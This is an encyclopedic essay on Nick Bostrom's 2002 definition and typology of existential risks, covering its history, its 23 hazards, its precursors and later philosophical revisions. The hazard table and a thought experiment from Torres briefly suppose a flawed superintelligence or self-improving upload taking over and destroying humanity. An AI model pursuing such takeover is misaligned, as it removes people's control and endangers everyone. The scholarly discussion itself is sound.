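# Bostrom's 2002 definition and typology of existential risks

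## The 2002 paper, its list of hazards and its vocabulary

In *Existential Risks: Analyzing Human Extinction Scenarios and Related Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as an event or process that could kill everyone, or leave people alive but permanently unable to achieve most of their potential. The article appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in March 2002, when he was at Yale University. He sorted these risks into four classes, which he called bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, and listed 23 ways they might come about. He also argued that people cannot learn to handle these risks through trial and error, as they do with most others, because an existential disaster leaves no second chance.

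Few scholars had studied existential risks as a whole. Bostrom thought this was partly because the technologies were new and the work was speculative and cross-disciplinary, and partly because people were reluctant to think about something so depressing.

### How the paper came about

Bostrom first presented the material as a talk at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto, California, held from 20 to 22 April 2001. Eric Drexler, who wrote the first book on nanotechnology, and Christine Peterson had founded the institute in 1986 to prepare the world for that technology, according to *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), the Oxford research group that Bostrom later directed, lists the talk as *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches: How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong*. In the Foresight Institute's programme (2001), Drexler opens both full days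 with a talk on nanotechnology and how it combines with information technology. Bostrom spoke in a special interest group, one of the smaller meetings.

Bostrom then expanded the talk into a paper and sent Foresight a note about it. In the note, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he said that he wanted to get a better view of the "threat picture" and had paid particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology. He also wondered whether the text might grow into a Foresight white paper. Nanotechnology comes first in the finished list, perhaps partly because of this audience, though Bostrom also had arguments for putting it there.

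On 12 May 2001 Bostrom (2001) announced the draft on the Extropians mailing list, an online forum where many people first encountered transhumanism, the view that humans can and should use technology to end ageing and greatly extend their abilities. He told readers that he would also present the paper at the Transvision conference in Berlin. In the draft's abstract he named nanotechnology and machine intelligence but not nuclear war, and he wrote of threats to the potential of "human civilization". In the published version he added nuclear holocaust and replaced "human civilization" with Earth-originating intelligent life, which includes descendants who are no longer human.

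Mark Walker, a philosopher at the University of Toronto and the journal's editor-in-chief, announced the published version on 8 March 2002 in *New Issues of JET* (Walker 2002). The World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and the British thinker David Pearce had founded in 1998, had started the journal as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Bostrom was therefore writing for a movement he had helped to organise, and he takes some of its beliefs for granted, above all that humans may one day turn themselves into something much greater. The article did go through peer review, and he thanks several anonymous referees in it.

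### Scope, intensity and the definition

Bostrom begins with risks in general, which he measures along three dimensions: scope (the size of the group at risk), intensity (how badly each member would suffer), and probability (the best current subjective estimate of how likely the bad outcome is). He then sets probability aside, combines three grades of scope with two of intensity in a grid, and gives an example for each cell.

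| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of your car | Death |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X (existential risk) |

In the version on his own website, Bostrom (2002) has a fatal car crash in place of death.

In this scheme, a global risk affects all of humankind and its successors. An endurable harm may be enormous, but its victims can recover from it or find ways of coping. A terminal harm destroys its victims or irreversibly cripples them, so that they lose most of their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. Besides death, Bostrom counts permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence as terminal for a person, and he gives permanent enslavement as another example of a local terminal risk.

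An existential risk is a risk that is both global and terminal. Bostrom defines it formally, in a wording that he later revised, as one that threatens to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life, or else to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The two halves of the definition match the two kinds of terminal harm, destruction and irreversible crippling, which is why extinction is not the only existential disaster. (An existential disaster is the outcome itself, as opposed to the risk of it.)

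Bostrom calls a risk endurable if humanity as a whole could eventually recover from it. His examples include a world war with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, major global recessions, moderate global warming and even a worldwide dark age, provided that it passes. He adds that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable. A risk that humanity could endure may still be terminal for a smaller group. The ten-year empire could be terminal for the peoples it persecuted, and Bostrom thinks a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could be terminal for the cities most likely to be attacked without being an existential risk.

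### Posthumanity and the four classes

The definitions of three of the four classes use the word "posthumanity", Bostrom's name for a society of beings that far exceed present humans in intellect, physical capacity and lifespan, and that humans might one day be able to become. Bostrom (2003), in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, clarifies that the word does not cover everything that comes after the human era, or imply that ordinary humans have disappeared. Posthumans could be artificial intelligences, enhanced versions of minds uploaded to computers, or biological people whose many small alterations add up to a profound one.

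Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes. A bang is the relatively sudden extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, by accident or by a deliberate act of destruction. In a crunch, human life continues in some form but can never develop into posthumanity. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it covers only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything that people value.

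A human race that survived for a million years but could never advance beyond its present level would have suffered a crunch. Bostrom explicitly counts even a failure to develop technological civilization as an existential disaster, so he does not regard giving up technology as a way to safety.

### The projected technologies

Much of the list depends on technologies that did not exist in 2002. One is superintelligence, an intellect that would far surpass the ablest people at almost everything, from scientific discovery to sound judgement and social skills. In *FAQ*, an early draft of this definition, Bostrom (1998) deliberately left open how a superintelligence might be built and whether it would be conscious. It might run on a digital computer or a network of them, or be a human brain with extra circuitry. In the 2003 text he separates weak superintelligence, a human-like mind that simply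 runs faster, from strong superintelligence, which is also better in kind. He gives the example of a dog's brain, which would not equal a human intellect however fast it ran.

An upload is a mind transferred from a biological brain to a computer. Researchers would first scan the brain in enough detail to record how the neurons connect and how strong each connection is. They would then combine that map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and emulate the brain's processes on a powerful computer. Bostrom specifies that a successful transfer would preserve the original mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness, although transhumanists disagree about whether the original person would have survived. Nobody has yet uploaded even a fly. Patrick Mineault (2026) pointed this out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* in September 2026, after videos of a virtual fly playing computer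 games had spread online. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

Molecular nanotechnology is the projected ability to build complex objects with atomic precision. Its central device, in Drexler's conception, is the assembler, a molecular machine with tiny computer-controlled arms that position reactive molecules precisely for each chemical reaction. The nearest thing in nature is the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells by joining amino acids one by one in a set order. An advanced assembler could make almost any chemically stable structure, including a copy of itself. Self-copying would make its products cheap, but it is also the source of the danger, because the machine could multiply without a factory. In 2003 Bostrom reported a common guess among enthusiasts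 that the first assembler would arrive around 2018, give or take a decade, but none had been built by the end of that year.

### The 23 hazards

Bostrom lists 11 bangs, 5 crunches, 4 shrieks and 3 whimpers. Four of the 23 entries, one in each class, cover unforeseen hazards.

| Class and rank | Hazard | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Bang 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Someone releases self-copying machines that destroy the biosphere |
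| Bang 2 | Nuclear holocaust | All-out war kills everyone, directly or through its aftermath |
| Bang 3 | Shutdown of a simulation | The world is a computer simulation, and it stops |
| Bang 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | Its makers mistakenly give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind |
| Bang 5 | Genetically engineered biological agent | A doomsday virus spreads, by malice or mistake |
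| Bang 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology ("gray goo") | Self-copying machines escape control |
| Bang 7 | Something unforeseen | Catch-all |
| Bang 8 | Physics disasters | A high-energy experiment sets off a process that destroys the Earth |
| Bang 9 | Naturally occurring disease | A natural pandemic, which travel and crowded cities help to spread |
| Bang 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | A body more than 1 km across, and probably 3 to 10 km, strikes the Earth |
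| Bang 11 | Runaway global warming | Warming feeds on itself, as it may have done on Venus |
| Crunch 1 | Resource depletion or ecological destruction | After a collapse, survivors lack the easily reached coal, oil and minerals to rebuild |
| Crunch 2 | Misguided world government or another static social equilibrium | A stable order stops technological progress for good |
| Crunch 3 | "Dysgenic" pressures | Selection favours fertility over intellect for many generations |
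| Crunch 4 | Technological arrest | The step to posthumanity proves too difficult |
| Crunch 5 | Something unforeseen | Catch-all |
| Shriek 1 | Take-over by a transcending upload | One uploaded mind improves itself far beyond all others and imposes its wishes |
| Shriek 2 | Flawed superintelligence | It takes over and carries out faulty goals |
| Shriek 3 | Repressive totalitarian global regime | Rulers permit only a small part of what a posthuman world could offer |
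| Shriek 4 | Something unforeseen | Catch-all |
| Whimper 1 | Evolution that erodes human potential or core values | Competition favours beings that drop whatever people now value |
| Whimper 2 | Destruction by an extraterrestrial civilization | Aliens slowly conquer or destroy a civilization that spans galaxies |
| Whimper 3 | Something unforeseen | Catch-all |

Bostrom ranked the hazards within each class roughly by probability, with the most probable first. He offered the ranking as a basis for discussion rather than a firm assertion. His only numerical estimate, at least 25 percent, is for existential disaster as a whole. Parts of the ranking are hard to reconcile with his own comments. For example, he placed "dysgenic" pressures above technological arrest, although he thought natural human evolution was much too slow to matter before other developments overtook it.

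The catch-all category comes seventh among the bangs, ahead of physics disasters, natural disease, asteroids and runaway warming. Bostrom evidently thought humanity was more likely to die of something nobody had yet imagined than of any one of those four.

The classes sort outcomes, not causes, so one cause can appear in several of them. A badly made superintelligence causes a bang if it wipes out intelligent life, and a shriek if it takes over and shapes a posthuman world around its faulty goals. A world government could cause a crunch by halting progress altogether, or a shriek by allowing posthumanity but forbidding most of what would be good about it. Nuclear war is listed as a bang, but the result would be a crunch if survivors never regained modern technology.

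Bostrom also named hazards that he left off the list of bangs because they seemed too unlikely to wipe out humanity. They include supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, solar flares, supervolcanoes, air pollution, the loss of biodiversity and a gradual decline in human fertility. In a note to the shrieks, he gave an extremely small probability to a scenario popular in the mass media, in which robots of roughly human ability exterminate humans in a conventional war.

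## Earlier thinking that the paper drew on

Specialists already knew about most of the individual hazards in the 2002 paper. Bostrom relied heavily on the Canadian philosopher John Leslie for ways in which humanity could go extinct. He took the idea of self-copying machines from Drexler, and his picture of posthuman life from transhumanist writing, including his own. Jonathan Schell and Derek Parfit had argued in the 1980s that extinction is far worse than any disaster that leaves survivors to rebuild. Bostrom does not cite them, but later histories of the subject do.

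### John Leslie's catalogue of dangers

Bostrom calls Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) excellent. He cites it on the odds of nuclear war, the world's stock of plutonium, past mass extinctions and the ethics of human extinction, and he thanks Leslie for commenting on the paper. The publisher advertised the book as the first comprehensive survey of possible catastrophes, but Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on existential risk, point to an earlier book, *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov.

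Ronald Bracewell, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, set out Leslie's list of risks in *Apocalypse sooner or later*, a 1996 review in Times Higher Education. Leslie began with seven already recognised risks, among them nuclear war, pollution and disease. He added seven often overlooked natural disasters, such as volcanic eruptions and a nearby supernova, and nine more dangers that he classed as man-made, including genetic engineering, nanotechnology, computers and an unwillingness to rear children. He also listed "risks from philosophy", such as Schopenhauer's pessimism about whether life is worth living.

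All of Bostrom's 11 bangs except the shutdown of a simulated world have a counterpart in Leslie's list. Bostrom's catch-all category has a precedent in Leslie's "something-we-know-not-what", which Leslie listed twice, once for nature and once for human activity. Bostrom dropped Leslie's volcanoes, supernovae and pollution, and classed hostile extraterrestrials among the whimpers.

Leslie also estimated the risk of extinction within five centuries. In *The end is nigh* (1996), an article that appeared a month before the book, he put it at 40 percent. He had started from 5 percent and raised the figure because of the doomsday argument, which treats the position of people alive today in human history as evidence about how long that history will last. In the book he put humanity's chance of surviving the five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which leaves a risk of about 30 percent.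 Bracewell objected that Leslie had discussed probability at length and then declined to combine the separate risks, as an actuary would. The objection seems fair, because two figures that far apart, published within weeks of each other, look like an informed person's impression rather than a calculation.

Bostrom also relied on Leslie for much of the ethics. Leslie attacked philosophers who regard ethics as only a way of reducing conflict among whatever people happen to exist. On their view, people who would never be born if humanity died out have no right to exist, so letting it die out does not wrong them. Leslie thought these doctrines would themselves threaten human survival if people listened to philosophers. Bostrom refers readers to Leslie's chapter on the question, "Why Prolong Human History?", in *The End of the World*. In his own paper, Bostrom says only that the definition of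 a bang assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. He concedes that if this assumption were false, collective suicide would not be an existential disaster.

In *Doom soon?*, the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö (1997) sympathised with Leslie's main argument but complained that Leslie had neglected what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. This is the idea that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people, because total well-being would be greater. Anyone who counts missing future people as a loss has to say whether more people are always better, and if not, why not. Bostrom did not discuss the problem in 2002 either.

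### Joy, Drexler and the transhumanists

Many people had already heard about these dangers by the time Bostrom wrote. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine. Joy feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could give small groups immense destructive power. Beard and Torres report that he wanted people to stop developing the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He hoped for a society founded on altruism instead of a technological utopia.

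Bostrom mentioned the controversy over Joy's article and thanked Joy for discussions, but he reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Joy could treat giving up a technology as a sacrifice people might make for safety, whereas Bostrom counted a permanent halt as a disaster in itself. He also doubted that a ban on a commercially valuable technology could hold everywhere.

Bostrom took the danger of self-replicating machines, and the idea of a worldwide defence against them, from Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*. He took two arguments from 1998 working papers by the economist Robin Hanson, who also commented on the draft. The first is that a race to colonise space could favour those who use all their resources to colonise further. The second is that the absence of visible aliens suggests that some step towards an advanced civilization is very improbable, and that this step might still lie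 ahead of us. Bostrom cites *Friendly AI*, a 2001 text by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, on the risk of a badly programmed superintelligence.

For the word "posthumanity", Bostrom cites the 1999 version of *The Transhumanist FAQ*, which he had written with others. He also cites his own working papers on simulated worlds and on the future of human evolution. His sources differ roughly by class of risk. Most of the bangs were in Leslie's survey, and some had worried scientists for decades. The shrieks and whimpers came largely from a small circle of people who took uploading, superintelligence and space colonisation seriously and read and commented on one another's work.

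### The four names

Bostrom explains the names of his four categories in a note. "Bang" and "whimper" come from the last lines of T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men" (1925), in which the world ends with a whimper and not a bang. All four words appear in the title of a book by the philosopher of physics John Earman, *Bangs, Crunches, Whimpers, and Shrieks* (1995). The book is about general relativity, particularly singularities, where the theory breaks down.

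Bostrom borrowed the words but not their meanings in physics. In cosmology, a big crunch is the collapse of the whole universe, while in Bostrom's crunch human life goes on. Eliot's line can also mislead, since it suggests that a whimper is any slow or quiet ending. In Bostrom's scheme, a whimper can happen only to a civilization that is already posthuman.

### Schell's second death

The American journalist Jonathan Schell wrote a series of articles about nuclear war for *The New Yorker* that became the book *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). He thought that with some 20,000 megatons of explosive power in existence, nobody could rule out extinction. He did not claim it was certain, because a nuclear war might never happen, the two sides might hold some weapons back, or the natural world might withstand the effects.

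Schell then argued that the risk of extinction differs in kind from every other risk, because people can go on with their purposes after other losses, while extinction would end all human purposes and leave no second chance. He concluded that people must treat the mere possibility of extinction as if it were a certainty, because the stake is infinite and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity".

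That last step goes too far. If every chance of extinction is infinitely bad, then a one-in-a-billion risk is as bad as an even chance, and nobody could decide which danger to deal with first. Bostrom avoids this problem by treating probability as a separate dimension of risk. He thinks even a chance of around 1 percent would deserve very serious attention, but he does not regard it as equivalent to certainty.

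To show what would be lost, Schell compared two catastrophes. In one, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive and may eventually repopulate the Earth. In the other, an otherwise harmless substance sterilises everyone, so nobody dies early, but within a lifetime or so no people are left. Schell called the death of the species a "second death", separate from the deaths of all the people in it, because it prevents all future generations from existing. Bostrom's definition covers the sterilisation case, although it happens too slowly to fit easily among his "bangs".

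Schell had also thought about how far people could undo dangerous knowledge. He imagined a council that destroys all nuclear weapons, then the factories that make them, then the factories that make those factories, and finally the blueprints. Even this would delay the weapons' return by only some decades, because people who still knew the physics could rebuild everything. His example is relevant to Joy's proposal but does not refute it, because Joy hoped to stop some knowledge before anyone had acquired it.

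Schell feared that nuclear explosions would destroy the ozone layer and so make the planet uninhabitable. According to the critic Jim Holt in The New York Review of Books, that theory has not held up. Schell's argument about future generations does not depend on it, since any cause of extinction would produce the same loss.

### Parfit's comparison

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave that argument its best-known form on the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills them all. Everyone would agree that the first war is worse than peace and that the second is worse still, but Parfit asked which difference is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

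Most people would be right if only the number of deaths mattered. About five billion people were alive then, so the war with survivors would kill about 4.95 billion, and extinction would add only 50 million. Parfit's answer depends on the future that survivors make possible. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so nearly all of human history could still lie ahead. According to Beard and Torres, the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that some 500 trillion people, about 100,000 times the population of Parfit's day, might yet live if humanity lasted another 10 million years.

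Parfit offered two reasons for caring about this future. Utilitarians would care about the happiness that future people could have. Others, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, might care more about science, art and progress towards a just world, all of which extinction would cut short.

Many philosophers reject the assumption that failing to create happy people is a loss. Jan Narveson, whom Beard and Torres quote, was "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) examines a similar position, on which extinction in itself makes things neither better nor worse, and what matters is doing the best one can for each person who exists or ever will. Someone who accepts this position has little reason to agree with Parfit, and can still think that the war with survivors accounts for most of the harm.

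If Parfit is right, the harm of a disaster jumps when nobody is left to recover, rather than rising steadily with the number of deaths, which is a reason to put extinction in its own category. In Bostrom's grid, a war that kills everyone is existential, while one that kills 99 percent of people is a global endurable risk if the survivors eventually rebuild. This closely resembles Parfit's view, but it does not prove that Bostrom took the idea from him. Other writers were making related arguments in the 1980s. McMahan (1986), for example, objected that people debating whether it was better to be "red or dead" were ignoring what nuclear war would do to future generations.

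### Two histories of the idea

The intellectual historian Thomas Moynihan, who wrote *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction* (2020), begins much earlier. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* recounts his argument that for most of Western history people assumed that whatever mattered could never vanish for good. Aristotle believed that the arts and sciences had repeatedly developed and perished. Many later thinkers supposed that other planets were full of intelligent beings, so intelligent life would have continued elsewhere if one world were lost.

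Moynihan distinguishes extinction from religious apocalypse. An apocalypse has a purpose and usually leads to a judgement or an afterlife, whereas extinction would be a pointless accident, after which the universe would carry on with nobody to judge it. Serious thinking about human extinction began in the Enlightenment, as fossils gradually persuaded naturalists that species die out. Darwin later strengthened the case by placing humans among the other animals. People also needed a way to reason about events that had never happened, and here Moynihan credits the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, whose work helped others treat probability as a degree of belief and not only as an observed frequency. Bostrom's framework needs this kind of probability because humans have never gone extinct before.

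Beard and Torres focus more on when existential risk became a field of research. They describe novelists and worried scientists as its forerunners, and date the field from Bostrom's paper. They divide its history into three overlapping waves. The first was transhumanist. The second grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good, and the third draws on disaster studies and the study of complex systems.

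Beard and Torres say the first wave rested on two values, the transhumanist hope of going beyond human biology and a form of utilitarianism that aims at the greatest total well-being. They think this limited its appeal, since most people do not share these values. Transhumanism is plain in the 2002 paper, but utilitarianism is harder to find there. The calculations of enormous future populations that Beard and Torres cite come from an article Bostrom published in 2003. In 2002 he left open how much it matters that people now alive reach the posthuman future, and he offered his moral rule only as a rule of thumb.

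### What was new in 2002

Schell, Parfit and Leslie had all set extinction apart from other disasters. Novelists had imagined permanent failure without extinction, and Bostrom cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a picture of a stable society that has stopped progressing. Bostrom's contribution was to put both outcomes into one category. Beard and Torres see this shift in focus from humanity's survival to its potential as a major change, along with his decision to study all the hazards as one subject.

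Parfit's comparison helps to explain why the definition covers more than extinction. The war that kills 99 percent of people is so much better than extinction only because the survivors may rebuild. If they never did, and their descendants lived in poverty until they died out, most of the future that Parfit wanted to protect would still be lost, so his reason for setting extinction apart also applies to some disasters with survivors.

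The classification was also new. Leslie had grouped dangers by their causes and by how well people recognised them. Bostrom grouped them first by what would be left afterwards, then by cause within each class. This let him include failures that come after humanity has survived its most dangerous period, which would not appear in a list of ways humanity could die out.

But Bostrom's category covers more than Parfit's argument supports. Suppose the survivors of the war rebuilt the civilization of 1984 and kept it going, in peace and comfort, for a billion years. By Parfit's utilitarian reasoning, they would have preserved a vast amount of happiness, and the war would have been far less bad than extinction. Bostrom would still call the outcome a crunch, because they never became posthuman. To agree with him, a reader must also believe, as the transhumanists did before him, that posthuman life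 would be so much better than the best human life that missing it is an existential disaster.

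## What the definition says and how it has been revised

Bostrom did not define "potential" in 2002, so it is unclear whether his definition would count a comfortable billion years without posthumans as a disaster. Several other terms in the definition also need interpreting. He and other philosophers have since revised the wording, partly because the original gives odd results in some cases.

### Earth-originating intelligent life

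"Earth-originating intelligent life" covers humans, whatever they evolve into and any intelligent beings they create. Bostrom explained why he chose this broad term in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012, published in *Global Policy* in 2013). He saw no reason to think that the limits of a biological species match the limits of what people have reason to value. In his view, a change that left humans unable to interbreed with the people of today might be very desirable.

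Bostrom took "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) asks whether intelligent life would have survived if a long volcanic winter killed every human but spared the chimpanzees. By Bostrom's standard, it would not. A new intelligent species might evolve later, but he thought this far from certain, and that species might lack the qualities that people value.

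Torres also describes a case in which the broad term seems to lead to the wrong result. Researchers upload the mind of a religious extremist, which copies itself many times. The copies make themselves superintelligent, kill all humans, colonise the cosmos and live happily from then on. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and, by transhumanist standards, fulfilled its potential, so the formal definition does not count the slaughter as an existential disaster. Torres calls this the Problem of Bad Extinction.

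A narrower term has the opposite fault. Bostrom also wrote in 2002 that an existential risk imperils "humankind as a whole", and many people use the phrase to mean the end of *Homo sapiens*. But if humans slowly evolved into a wiser and more altruistic species, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, and hardly anyone would call that a disaster. Torres suggests defining the threatened group as the current population or any future population "that we care about". This solves both problems, but people who care about different descendants would disagree about which events are existential disasters.

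### Permanently, drastically and potential

The word "permanently" excludes any setback from which humanity eventually recovers, however late. Torres finds this too strict, because a civilization could be crippled for millions of years, then recover, and under this definition never have suffered an existential disaster. Bostrom seems willing to accept this, since in 2012 he called a delay of several million years "brief" compared with the time that would remain afterwards.

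Bostrom put no figure on "drastically". In his definitions of shrieks and whimpers, people lose nearly everything they could have achieved, so a permanent loss of a third of humanity's potential would presumably not count as an existential risk, even if it were far worse than any war in history. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* calls such losses "non-existential trajectory changes", and adds that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant.

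"Potential" is the most problematic term in the definition. Bostrom admitted in 2002 that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. For example, if a good posthuman future must include as many as possible of the people now alive, even a smooth transition eighty years away would be a major existential risk, because nearly all of those people would have died by then. He declined to settle the question.

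Torres doubts that anyone could settle it. Transhumanists associate potential with greater abilities and continued growth, while an anarcho-primitivist might think life will reach its full potential once people return to hunting and gathering. Like Beard and Torres, Cremer and Kemp (2024) say in *Democratising Risk* that the dominant approach rests on values most people do not share. They consider this undemocratic in a field that claims to speak for humanity.

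By 2012 Bostrom agreed that the concept was partly evaluative, and compared it with "democracy". A jar of pebbles is clearly not a democracy, but some real governments are hard to classify without taking a political position. He also argued that people may be badly mistaken about what is valuable, and should therefore preserve and improve their ability to find out and to act on what they learn. People with very different values could accept this, but Bostrom also wanted humanity to acquire far greater technological power, which the primitivist would reject.

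### Two definitions in one paper

The 2002 paper defines existential risk twice. Its grid of risks classifies an existential risk as global and terminal, where a terminal harm kills people or leaves them unable to live "the sort of life they aspire to". The formal definition refers to the potential of intelligent life, regardless of what people want.

The test for terminal harm and the formal definition can conflict. Suppose a world government persuades everyone to want a simple farming life, and their descendants live contentedly that way for a million years. The harm is not terminal, because they have the life they aspire to. But they have suffered an existential disaster under the formal definition, given how Bostrom understands potential. Huxley's *Brave New World* is a similar case, because its rulers condition people to enjoy the lives assigned to them.

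Ageing, by contrast, looks both global and terminal because it kills people everywhere in every generation, yet the species survives. According to Torres, this problem led Bostrom to add a "transgenerational" level to the scale of scope in 2008. Torres objected that the new scale mixed space with time. A survivable heritable mutation, for example, might affect only one person at any moment but many generations over time.

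In the 2012 version, existential risks must affect all or almost all future generations, and "crushing" replaces "terminal". A crushing harm causes death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life, so aspirations are no longer a criterion. The contented farmers are still a difficult case. Bostrom says that permanent stagnation is crushing, but the farmers' lives may be no worse than their ancestors' lives, only worse than the lives people could have had. The formal definition is therefore a better guide to his meaning than either grid.

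### What counts as a risk

Bostrom counts a danger as a risk if people cannot rule it out with what they know at the time, even if they later learn that it was never possible. His main example is the fear that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. In 2012 he gave the example of a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion. Someone who cannot tell whether the lion is there has good reason to stay out if the expected harm of going in exceeds the expected benefit.

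Bostrom considers this the core wisdom of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against possible harms before they have proof. He is wary of stronger versions, such as those that assign the burden of proof when someone introduces a risky new procedure.

In 2002 Bostrom asked for the best current estimate of a risk, and he later specified the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the available evidence, so not every private fear counts as a serious risk. He offered betting odds as an illustration, but noted that betting on human extinction would be foolish because nobody could collect the winnings.

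On this account, a risk can vanish when people learn something, even if nothing else changes. It can also rest on very poor evidence. In a note to the 2012 article, Bostrom allows that people in earlier centuries may not have been unreasonable to fear a religious doomsday, or to think that prayer or the persecution of witches might avert it. The example shows how much harm people can do in response to a risk that exists only relative to what they know.

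Very few disasters can be ruled out entirely, so nearly everything depends on how likely they are, and a calculation that puts the probability low may be wrong. Suppose scientists estimate the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their analysis is seriously flawed. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand when the analysis is flawed, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the scientists' estimate. Bostrom thinks the possibility of such an error often accounts for most of the risk when a disaster seems very unlikely.

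### Three borderline cases

Bostrom classes a ten-year Nazi-style empire as endurable, but that judgment depends on knowing that it ended after ten years. Nobody could have known that in its first year. If people then had good reason to think that it might rule the world for ever and cripple humanity's future, they faced an existential risk, even though no existential disaster followed.

Bostrom states flatly that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan is not an existential risk. This is hard to reconcile with his remarks on an all-out nuclear war, which he says qualifies as long as nobody can be sure humanity would survive it. He also notes that the climatic effects of a large nuclear war are poorly understood. By the same standard, the smaller war would be an existential risk with a very low probability. He may have thought the chance too small to mention, but his definition sets no minimum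 probability.

The third case is voluntary extinction. Supporters of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement hope that people will choose to stop having children. In 2002 Bostrom exempted collective suicide if it is better never to have existed, as Silenus tells King Midas in Greek myth, but not if people chose it mistakenly. A species that kills itself for good reasons has still annihilated itself, so the wording of the definition does not exempt it, and Bostrom had to add the exception as an unstated assumption.

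### The 2012 revision

In Bostrom's second definition, an existential risk is one that threatens intelligent life from Earth with "premature extinction", or with a drastic and permanent loss of its potential for "desirable future development". Extinction is premature if it comes before technological maturity, the point at which a civilization's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest achievable. Technological maturity also replaces posthumanity in his revised list of four classes.

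The word "premature" corrects a flaw in the 2002 definition, which covered any annihilation, however late. All life will presumably end when the universe runs out of usable energy, but Bostrom had already said in 2002 that this would not be an existential disaster, because humanity could have achieved a good part of its potential by then.

He also reversed his position on voluntary extinction. Every premature extinction now counts as an existential catastrophe (another term for an existential disaster), even if some theories of value would judge it fairly harmless. The definition no longer requires the event to be bad overall. If Silenus were right and humanity chose to die out before reaching technological maturity, Bostrom would not have called it a disaster in 2002. In 2012 he would have called it an existential catastrophe, though possibly a good one. The later version lets people who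 disagree about the value of human life agree on which extinctions to count.

In the same article, Bostrom extends the idea of risk to doubts about values. People may know exactly what a change will do and still be unable to tell whether it would be terrible. If they reasonably judge that it might be, he counts it as an existential risk, even if it would not actually be bad. He imagines a completely reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that only seemed desirable.

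### From lost potential to lost expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, tested the definitions on two imaginary tyrannies. In the first, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and nobody has any chance of escape. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Someone who equated existential catastrophe with extinction would have to count the eruption as the catastrophe, even though the regime's takeover did most of the damage. Bostrom's definition correctly identifies the takeover as the catastrophe.

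In the second case humanity has a slight chance of escape. If the takeover does not count as an existential catastrophe, the term excludes the sort of event that people should try to prevent. If it does count and humanity later escapes, a loss defined as permanent turns out to be temporary. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. They meant objective probabilities, not personal estimates. On their view the takeover is a catastrophe even if humanity escapes, and the escape is an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected value.

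Five years later, *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) returned to potential, defining an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*). Ord explains that humanity loses its potential when it gets locked into a bad set of futures, such as extinction, a collapse without recovery or a lasting dystopia. He includes cases in which a remote chance of recovery remains, which deals with the second tyranny. He deliberately leaves the threshold vague and does not say exactly how possible futures determine potential. According to Convergence Analysis, he does not mean the word "humanity" to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*.

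In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves tries to make "potential" precise. She first considers defining it as the value of the best future still possible. Hardly anything would then count as a catastrophe, because almost no future becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle recreate humanity. She next considers defining it as how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could, but this leaves out lasting tyrannies, which are catastrophes largely because people will not act well. She concludes that potential should be understood as expected value.

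Her test compares three quantities. Let E be the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) its expected value if event C happened, and E(X) its expected value if humanity went extinct at once and without pain. C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 percent but thinks 50 percent would also be reasonable.

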